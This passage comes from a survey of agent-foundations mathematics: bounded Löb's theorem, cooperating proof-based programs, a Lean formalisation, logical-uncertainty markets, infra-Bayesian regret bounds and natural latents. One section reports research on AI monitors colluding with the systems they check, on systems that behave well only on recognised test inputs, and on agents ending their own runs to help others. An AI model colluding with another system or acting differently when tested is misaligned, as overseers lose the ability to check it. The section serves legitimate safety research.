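FairBot may search for a proof forever, so it might never make a move. Critch, then at MIRI, studied FairBot(k), a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He counted characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

When FairBot(k) plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. It is natural to expect instead that both searches will run out and both programs will defect, even when k is 10^100, because neither program is instructed to cooperate without a proof. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question without a hint, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

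Critch's argument uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □[n]P for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate". In rough terms, the theorem says:

If a proof system proves that □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is some number K such that the system proves p(k) for every k > K.

Here f is a computable function that grows fast enough. The proof system must also be reasonably efficient. For example, it needs a compact notation for large numbers, such as ordinary digits, because writing 1,000 as a thousand repeated symbols would use up the character limit on the numbers alone.

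The result also covers programs that share no code, so it avoids CliqueBot's weakness. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The limit on the proof's length rises with the length of the opponent's code, at a rate set by a function G. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if those limits differ.

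Critch published the bounded theorem in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In 2026 Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, was collecting open problems in AI safety for other mathematicians. In July he had one AI model generate about 200 pages of candidate problems overnight and asked another, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check them. While checking a problem about proof lengths, Sol found a gap in the theorem's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July 2026.

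Levine doesn't describe the gap itself, but one of his open problems is to choose a specific proof system and "establish the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". This wording suggests that the proof system must itself be able to prove that f outgrows the relevant bound, whereas the informal statement in Critch's preprint requires only that f does outgrow it. If so, the correction narrows the theorem without undermining what it says about FairBot.

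### The machine-checked proof

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the bounded theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a small piece of software called the kernel checks every step of a proof. This is better evidence for the theorem than a repaired argument on paper. Levine mentions earlier work by the same group that used a specially designed proof calculus. The newer paper uses Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

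Critch had derived the theorem from four assumptions about the efficiency of the proof system. One was that if a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof grows only linearly with ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is sufficient. This step takes about 96,000 of the formalisation's 159,000 lines. They then prove, without any of the efficiency assumptions, that two copies of FairBot(k), which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

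The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean source in about two months. A reader does not have to trust the agents' reasoning, because the Lean kernel checks it. But the kernel does not check whether the definitions mean what the researchers intended, so a sceptical reader should first examine the ten definitions on which all the results rest and the existing logic library they build on.

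The formalisation also settled some questions that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had raised in 2022. They had asked what happens when FairBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program produces the other, and the same exchange turns any proof in the system into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

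Another program, DIMCID(k), searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. The statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is logically equivalent to "I defect or my opponent defects", so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement and thereby make DIMCID defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects.

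| Program | Rule | What two copies do when k is large |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own | Cooperate |
| FairBot(k) | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | Cooperate |
| CupodBot(k) | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | Defect |
| DIMCID(k) | Defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" | Defect |
| PrudentBot(k) | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects | Depends on an open problem |

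Duclaux and most of the co-authors work at universities and research institutes in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and Canada. None of them is among the MIRI researchers whose careers are described above, and no personnel link to MIRI is known. But the paper is closely tied to MIRI's results, because it re-proves Critch's theorem and bases much of its analysis on it. A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns, *Formalized Agent Foundations*, covers the 2014 theory of programs with no limit on proof length.

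### How long the proofs must be

Nobody has calculated how large k must be before two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists, but parts of their argument use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a sentence that holds in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. The theorem establishes that a proof exists but doesn't provide the proof or its length.

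The argument works only if certain overheads, which grow with powers of the logarithm of k, stay below k. They do when k is large enough, but k may have to be very large. If the overhead were exactly (log₂ k)^16, for instance, it would stay below k only once k passed about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, since 16 is only the degree of the polynomial bound that the researchers proved.

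Levine asks how much longer a proof of P can be than a proof of □P → P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, would make the theorem usable for setting a limit on proof search. He suggests starting with two explicit programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest proof-length limit k at which they cooperate.

A more fundamental difficulty is that FairBot(k) sometimes needs to prove that its opponent's search for a proof will fail, and this may take more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and what was proved would be false. So the program defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols, because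 the search would have found a shorter one.

The length of the proof needed to show that a search has failed is connected to an open question in logic. For any fixed n, Peano arithmetic can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this fact needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs in their main table. The other nine depend on whether a proof of a failed search fits within the limit, and showing that it does would answer the open question of whether about n symbols are enough.

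The problem also affects PrudentBot, which is more demanding than FairBot because it also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In the 2014 paper, PrudentBot carried out this second check in a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic. A program with a limited budget cannot avoid the problem that way. Two copies of PrudentBot(k) cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough and defect otherwise.

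The length of consistency proofs seems relevant to tiling too. Gödel's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own consistency, but a program with a fixed limit on proof length only needs a guarantee that no proof within that limit reaches a contradiction, which the theory can prove. If the proof of this guarantee is short, an agent could prove it for a successor whose limit is nearly as large as its own. If the proof is long, each successor would need a much smaller limit than its parent, just as successors in the original problem needed ever weaker theories. Consistency is only part of what an agent would want to know about its successor, so even short proofs would leave most of the tiling problem unsolved.

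Some researchers study programs that don't rely on proofs. Instead, each program runs its opponent's code and responds to the result. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other for ever, so each occasionally acts without simulating. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that such programs can reach, and Levine notes that supporters consider the method more robust than one based on Löb's theorem. If they are right, proof length matters less for building cooperative programs, although it would still matter for understanding what programs can prove about one another.

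### From cooperation to collusion

Critch hoped this theory would eventually help people design cooperative agents. Duclaux and colleagues worry more about agents that cooperate when they shouldn't. Some AI safety proposals have one system criticise or monitor another. If the two collude, the human overseer loses the benefit of the check. Each system might gain by reporting the other, and mutual cooperation means that neither does.

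Real systems rarely have each other's full source code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a probability distribution over its possible opponents. The program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which the researchers call its level of caution. They measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1.

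They prove that transparency makes no difference if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes. The possible outcomes in pure program equilibrium are then the same as in the ordinary game. Testing an AI system from the outside has a similar problem, because a system that can recognise test inputs could behave well on them and differently elsewhere.

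They also ran simulations with eight programs, in which programs that scored above average became more common. With full transparency, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, the shift from defection to cooperation was abrupt. When programs compared how their opponents behaved and had a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

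The sharpness of the threshold depends partly on the researchers' assumption that the necessary proofs were too long for the pairings they could not settle. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The eight programs are also very simple, and Duclaux and colleagues accept that they differ greatly from neural networks. They cite the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others, as a reason to study collaboration. The incident is not evidence that real agents cooperate by proving theorems about each other's code.

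### Prices for sentences that nobody can settle

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in time that its opponent will cooperate, so it can't act on a strong suspicion. Levine points out that logical induction could assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, proposed an alternative to logical induction in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but object that it doesn't account for the meaning of "for every" and "there is". For example, if 7 has some property, then there is a number with that property, and market prices ought to reflect this. The objection is a little too strong, since prices do reflect the connection once the deductive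 process has released the relevant theorem. The theorem is needed because the market's built-in rules cover only "and", "or" and "not".

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that a logical inductor takes a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic for granted. They would prefer a market in which a formal theory gained credibility by making money, and they want to price claims about the physical world that have the same logical structure as mathematical claims.

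Some claims of this kind are easy to bet on. A bet on "Bob will die" can pay out when Bob dies. For "Bob is immortal", the buyer can receive a dollar immediately and return it if Bob dies. It is harder to bet on claims that no single event would confirm or refute, such as "there is an x such that, for every y, some relation holds between x and y".

Checking all numbers up to some limit, and then raising the limit, does not always settle such bets correctly. For example, the sentence "there is a largest number" is false, but if the market checks only the numbers up to 100, then 100 is the largest. The same thing happens at every other limit, so the bet would always look like a winner. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if a market covers sentences with four or more alternations of "there is" and "for every", no computable rule can give every sentence a value that approaches $1 if it is true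 and $0 if it is false.

Their solution is to let traders play a game for each sentence. The logician Jaakko Hintikka had described a game between a Verifier, who wins if the sentence is true, and a Falsifier, who wins if it is false. In the market version, a player chooses a finite set of numbers on each turn. For "there is a largest number", the Verifier might choose 1,000 as the candidate, and the Falsifier would then choose 1,001. Anyone can check that 1,001 is larger than 1,000, so the Verifier loses. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as its Verifier.

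In financial terms, a "there is" sentence is an option, because its holder may exchange it for a claim about particular numbers they choose. A "for every" sentence is an obligation to accept an exchange the opponent chooses.

Much of the machinery comes from logical induction, including the polynomial-time traders and the supertrader that combines them. But the facts that settle bets come from a process that reveals simple truths one by one instead of from a theorem-prover, so the market doesn't depend on a particular formal theory. Each trader also specifies its demand for each sentence separately. In logical induction, demand for one sentence can depend on the prices of all the others, which makes the right prices much harder to find.

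The drawback is that a price is no longer simply a probability. A trader may be sure that a suitable number exists but have no idea how to find it, and then the right to choose one is worth little. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires showing how to construct it. A constructivist might welcome the change, but prices are now less useful for judging how likely a conjecture is to be true than they were in logical induction.

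Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality (2023) applies the idea of a market of programs to decisions rather than beliefs. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Oesterheld's examples include decisions that depend on unsolved logical questions, but only questions whose answers arrive at a fixed time. That restriction makes sense for an agent that learns from rewards, since the rewards have to arrive at some point, but it also means that the theory doesn't address the sentences that interest Sudhir and Tran-Thanh. Unlike the Warwick paper, the theory has a personnel link to MIRI, through Demski.

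### Trust and agents inside the world

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the original tiling paper, acknowledged two large gaps. The paper's approach had no good version for agents with bounded resources or for agents that reason with probabilities. The announcement attributed the second gap to "non-monotonicity". In formal logic, new axioms never invalidate an old proof, but new evidence can lower a probability, so a successor that has learned more may reject an action its parent would have approved.

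Demski's tiling work since 2024 continues this question most directly, and it does not require the agent to act only on formal proofs. Demski worked at MIRI, which also studied the tiling problem.

Alex Altair, an independent researcher since the beginning of 2022, studies another aspect of embedded agency. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he asks what it means for something to be an agent. He wants a formal definition of optimisation, which he understands as a process that steers a system into a small subset of its possible states. He also wants to be able to examine a machine-learning system and tell whether it contains an agent. This bears on subsystem alignment, the part of *Embedded Agency* about searches that accidentally produce programs with their own goals.

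Altair considers Hutter's AIXI a useful comparison but insufficient for his purposes. He is mostly interested in agents that are part of the system under study, so he uses dynamical systems theory, which describes how the state of a whole system changes over time. The agent is then some feature of that state, with no special channel separating it from everything else. He shares MIRI's broad question but leaves aside decision theory and game theory, partly because they are "comparatively well-trodden by MIRI" and partly because they have never interested him as much.

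Altair's group, Dovetail, has followed the same pattern. Its publication list, *Our Writings*, includes a new version of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator Theorem. Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system, although people still argue about whether their proof shows this. Dovetail's version covers a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment that tries to make some output as predictable as possible. The group has also written about the Internal Model Principle, a similar claim about regulators that respond to feedback.

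These are examples of what Dovetail calls selection theorems, which state that if a process selects agents for some kind of success, the agents will have a certain internal property, such as a model of the world. A giant lookup table that lists the right response to every situation is an obvious counterexample, because it would behave like an agent without containing a model of anything. Dovetail answers that, as the number of entries grows, a table needs a longer program than one that computes the responses. The selection process would therefore tend to reject the table, but only if it favours short programs.

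Much of this mathematics is older than MIRI, and the summaries in *Our Writings* do not mention tiling, Löb's theorem or logical induction. One project is clearly linked to a MIRI problem, however. A member of Altair's fellowship programme works on "ontology identification", the problem of finding, within an agent's model of the world, the things a goal refers to. Soares and Fallenstein raised the same problem in 2014 with their diamond example.

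## The learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which she published on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2018, takes up several of MIRI's problems with different mathematics. It starts from learning theory, which studies how well an algorithm is guaranteed to perform once it has seen enough data, rather than from the formal logic that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used. Its best-developed part is infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel built for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. Kosoy received funding from MIRI and worked on its questions, so her programme is a likely candidate for one that relies on MIRI's theorems, if any newer programme does.

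### Kosoy, Appel and MIRI

MIRI listed Kosoy as a research associate, but she explained in a public comment that MIRI funded her without employing her, and that she was not privy to its internal operation or secrets. She is therefore unlikely to have used MIRI's private research from after 2017 in her own programme, and anything she took from MIRI was probably public.

Appel's connection to MIRI is less clear. He and Kosoy work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding request on Manifund, lists the two of them as the whole team. They had spent about $400,000 in the year before the request. The money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. MIRI's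 share went to Kosoy herself and not to CORAL, so she is the personnel link to MIRI. There is no sign that Appel had a post or grant of his own there.

Kosoy wanted the Manifund money to hire a third researcher, but the request had raised nothing as of March 2026. MIRI was still among the funders of Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credited only ARIA and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. By then Kosoy also had a position in mathematics at the Technion.

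### Hypotheses that leave something out

In learning theory, "realizability" is the assumption that the true world is among an agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for an agent embedded in the physical world. The world is far more computationally complex than the agent, so any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large for the agent to handle.

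Even in a simple world, an agent's assumptions about other agents can fail. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. To do well against everything in H, Alice may need a strategy more complicated than anything in H. For example, if H contains every program that runs within a minute, a program that does well against all of them may need an hour. But if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a natural class that contains its own best learners is called the grain of truth problem, which Kosoy and Pathak describe as still open.

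One standard response, called agnostic learning, is to assume nothing about the environment and try only to match the best strategy on a fixed list. It often requires too much computation even for simple prediction tasks, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, it usually requires too much data.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the list of hypotheses but allows each one to be incomplete. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are much harder to predict and may react to what the robot did last week. A hypothesis can specify the probabilities for the objects and leave a range of possibilities for the people. The hypothesis is true if the world stays within that range, however complicated the people are.

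### A coin with an uncertain bias

The range of possibilities is a credal set, which is a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them. Requiring this costs nothing, because adding mixtures never changes the worst case. If Ψ is a credal set and f is a reward that depends on the outcome, the agent values f at its worst-case expectation:

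E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ

The agent picks the action for which this value is highest.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and a correct bet on either side pays $100. A Bayesian needs a single probability. If she treats every chance in the range as equally likely, her probability of heads is 0.45, so a bet on heads is worth $45 to her and a bet on tails $55. An infra-Bayesian values each bet by its worst case. A bet on heads is then worth only $30, since the chance of heads may be as low as 0.3, and a bet on tails is worth $40, since it may be as high as 0.6.

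If they have to name a side, both choose tails. But the infra-Bayesian can do better by flipping its own fair coin to decide which side to bet on.

| Choice | Expected payoff if the chance of heads is 0.3 | Expected payoff if it is 0.6 | Worst case | Bayesian's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $30 | $60 | $30 | $45 |
| Bet on tails | $70 | $40 | $40 | $55 |
| Choose a side at random | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

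Choosing at random guarantees $50 whatever the coin's bias. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) points out that a Bayesian always has some definite choice that is at least as good as randomising, but an agent that plans for the worst case may not have one.

Now suppose each bet costs $42. The Bayesian expects a profit on either bet and buys both. The infra-Bayesian refuses either bet on its own, since in the worst case it would lose an average of $12 on heads or $2 on tails. But it buys the two together, because they cost $84 and are certain to pay $100. No single probability of heads could produce this behaviour, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets must add up to $100, and the infra-Bayesian's add up to $70.

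People often behave in the same way. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Kosoy uses the experiment to introduce credal sets, which predate her programme. The philosopher Isaac Levi named them in the 1970s, and in 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences.

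A Bayesian could object that the infra-Bayesian gives up too much expected reward for safety. If the coin's chance of heads is really 0.4, betting on tails earns $60 on average, and nothing about an ordinary coin makes the worst case likely. Kosoy treats the opponent who picks the worst distribution as a mathematical way to express caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify, not as a claim that the world is hostile. This is a reasonable reading, but how much reward the agent gives up depends on how wide its set of distributions is, so it needs some way to learn a narrower one.

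### Finding oneself in the world

An embedded agent must also work out where it is in the world, which Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI never have to do. MIRI's researchers called the problem of learning from inside the world "naturalized induction". *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a formal solution.

Each hypothesis in their theory covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. Hypotheses may describe the physical world in different terms, so the agent doesn't have to settle on one physics in advance. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The agent's own program is one of these computations, so the transform can also locate the agent.

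For example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. If a screen somewhere would show a different digit depending on the output, that is a reason to think the universe is running the program. If the physical world would be exactly the same either way, the universe probably isn't running it.

This test requires uncertainty about the program's output. "2 + 2" has no alternative answer to compare with the actual one, so the universe always counts as running that sum. If every hypothesis is a single probability distribution, almost every program always counts as running. The theory therefore needs credal sets.

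The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future behaviour to compare actions sensibly and avoid the error in MIRI's five-and-ten problem. Infra-Bayesian physicalism thus addresses two MIRI problems together, without using Löb's theorem.

Kosoy has built an alignment proposal on this theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of the programme, describes "Physicalist Superimitation", a hypothetical protocol by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them. The protocol needs a way to find the user in the physical world, much as the agent has to find itself. Soares and Fallenstein had made value learning one of their topics in 2014, but they had no such protocol.

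The main objection is that the theory's "monotonicity principle" prevents such an agent from having some preferences that most people have. The principle means, roughly, that the agent can never think it worse for the universe to run more computations. Most people would rather nobody ran a detailed simulation of a person in agony, even if the alternative was to run nothing at all. An agent that could not share this preference would serve human values poorly.

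In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the theory and says every solution she knows requires "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She concedes the objection more than she answers it. She still considers the theory her best guess about naturalized induction, and she had found no new problems with it in the year since publication. If the principle stands, either human preferences are not what they seem or the theory describes a kind of agent that people should hesitate to build.

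Kosoy also reports that she made little progress on the theory's open problems that year, because she was mostly working on regret bounds.

### Regret bounds

Regret measures how much an agent loses because it has to learn. The usual setting is a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent chooses one of several "arms" and sees only what that arm produces. Kosoy first called her version "imprecise bandits" and later "robust bandits". Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and an adversary may pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Then:

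Regret after T rounds = T × V* − expected total reward

In the coin example, V* is $50 when random choice is allowed. An agent that expects to earn $4,700 over 100 rounds has a regret of $300. If regret grows in proportion to √T, 100 times as many rounds produce only 10 times as much regret, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

This is a weaker standard than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy gave up the stronger comparison because, in some problems with several steps per round, the regret under that standard grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no learner can do well.

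An agent must still learn to meet the weaker standard. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.58, and the agent also has the hypothesis that it lies between 0.55 and 0.6. Both hypotheses are then true, but under the narrower one, betting on heads guarantees an average of at least $55. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must eventually average about $55 or more, so it can't keep choosing at random, which averages $50. This partly answers the Bayesian's complaint about caution, if the agent's list contains a suitable narrow hypothesis.

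In her 2024 master's thesis, Kosoy applied the framework to traffic lights. Residents of a neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. Their average number of trips is constant, but the split depends on the weather, the films on offer and the timing of the lights. Each hypothesis fixes the total but not the split. Kosoy's algorithm chooses timings with a regret of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if drivers abruptly change their behaviour when a red light becomes too long.

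For the general linear case, in which each hypothesis is a point in a space of dimension Z and imposes W linear constraints on the outcome probabilities, her bound is roughly

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT)

The bound does not grow with the number of arms, which can be infinite. R measures how sensitive the constraints are to small changes in the hypothesis, and s describes the angle at which the constraints meet the edge of the space of probabilities. If that angle is shallow, s is small, and a slight error about the constraints can greatly change what the adversary may do.

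Appel and Kosoy reduced Z² to Z in 2025. With a ten-dimensional space of hypotheses, the new bound is a tenth of the old one, and the agent needs about a hundredth as many rounds to bring its guaranteed average loss down to a given level. They also covered robust Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the state that the agent faces next. With S states, A actions per state and T episodes of H steps each, their regret is about

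H × √(S³AT)

The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so the new bound is better in the long run. The earlier bound has an extra factor of H because that result allowed larger rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

Neither result came with a practical algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak supplied one in October 2026 for a special case, in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. Their learner keeps a region of outcomes that it currently treats as possible. It plays the arm whose worst outcome in that region is best, and enlarges the region when the observed average falls outside it.

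The simple version plays each arm for a block of n rounds.

1. The average of n noisy outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, so a block that brings no surprise costs about 1/√n per round, or T/√n in total.
2. A block that does bring a surprise may cost up to n. But each surprise at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so there are only about log n of them.
3. Total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms. The two parts balance when n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

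A better version ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the problem, and the known lower bound on their regret is also √T, so only the logarithmic factors could still be improved. The √T upper bound also grows polynomially with the dimensions, the range of rewards and 1/s. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved most of the T^(2/3) bound themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T after they gave it their notes.

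Kosoy and Pathak also prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, is enough. This limitation is serious because a simplex is the natural shape when there is a finite list of possible outcomes and the hypotheses constrain their probabilities. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot find the best arm efficiently. They also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

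These theorems are still far from covering AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. A bandit learner can try a bad arm, lose a little and choose from the same arms in the next round, but some real-world mistakes are permanent. In a funding request, Kosoy calls such dangers "traps" and leaves them to a theory of "metacognitive agents" that CORAL has yet to complete.

### MIRI's place in the proofs

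MIRI's clearest influence on the mathematics is in the forecasting method that Appel and Kosoy used in 2025. Their agent predicts what each action will lead to by using an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when the hypothesis rules them out. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds therefore can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because its bettor would then profit reliably and end up with more than all the money in the market.

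Another bettor, the pessimistic one, profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the arm really pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. That is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against the prediction. The pessimistic bettor wins money from the market until the estimate falls.

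Logical induction relies on a similar argument but has no useful explicit bound on its total error. Appel and Kosoy's market, which has a finite number of bettors, does have one. With 1,000 hypotheses and each round adding at most 1 to the error, there is a 99% chance that the total stays below about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

Appel and Kosoy write that earlier work inspired the idea, citing three papers: the 2017 presentation of logical induction by Garrabrant and his co-authors, Kosoy's own work on forecasting from the same year, and a 2005 paper by Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura, published well before MIRI's programme began. The proof doesn't use the logical induction criterion or any theorem about it. MIRI's work contributed to the design of the algorithm, so the connection is stronger than a passing citation but weaker than a result link.

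Kosoy and Pathak cite more of MIRI's work, but only to explain why the problem matters. They cite *Embedded Agency* for the claim that alignment needs better ways to learn when the truth is not among the hypotheses, and the work on FairBot for cases in which two players run similar code. They also cite reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Reflective oracles have brought some progress on the grain of truth problem, on which Taylor co-wrote a further paper in 2025. Kosoy and Pathak's learner uses none of this work, and their proof relies on standard results about random averages and on Daniel Bienstock's theorem about optimisation.

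The citations are a poor guide to where the questions came from. Appel and Kosoy's paper does not cite *Embedded Agency*, although both start from the problem of an agent too small to model its world. Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also reviewed a draft of Kosoy's 2023 overview. Kosoy still hopes to explain logical uncertainty, another of MIRI's original topics, but plans to do so by extending reinforcement learning theory.

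## Natural latents and condensation

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. MIRI's researchers worried about what happens to an agent's goals when its ontology changes, as in their 2014 example of an agent that is meant to produce diamond but does not model the world in terms of atoms. People face the same difficulty when they try to find their own concepts inside an AI system, whose ontology may differ from theirs.

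Two theories, natural latents and condensation, give conditions under which one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents outside MIRI. They had the central idea by the end of 2023 and published a paper on it in 2025. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, set out condensation in a 2025 manuscript. Levine introduces both theories to mathematicians as approaches to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that human minds cannot express.

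### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. In practice, though, concepts seem to carry over fairly well from one mind to another. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find what look like human concepts inside neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that a particular concept will carry over, which this evidence doesn't provide.

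They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements made in two places. Each model also has a latent variable, which the agent does not observe but posits to explain what it does observe. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent therefore contains everything that either observable reveals about the other.
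- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates the conditions with a short text. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" with equal probability if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability if it is tools. The topic is a natural latent for any two of the words because either word reveals the topic, and once the topic is known, one word doesn't help in guessing the other.

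The first word would not be a natural latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, since once the first word is known, there is nothing left to learn about it. But it fails redundancy, because if the second word is "dog", the first could still be either "cat" or "dog".

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. For an exact natural latent, there is a short argument that the conditions are sufficient:

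1. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two answers are independent too.
3. Two answers that always agree can be independent only if neither varies. For each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent therefore has a single possible value.

The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

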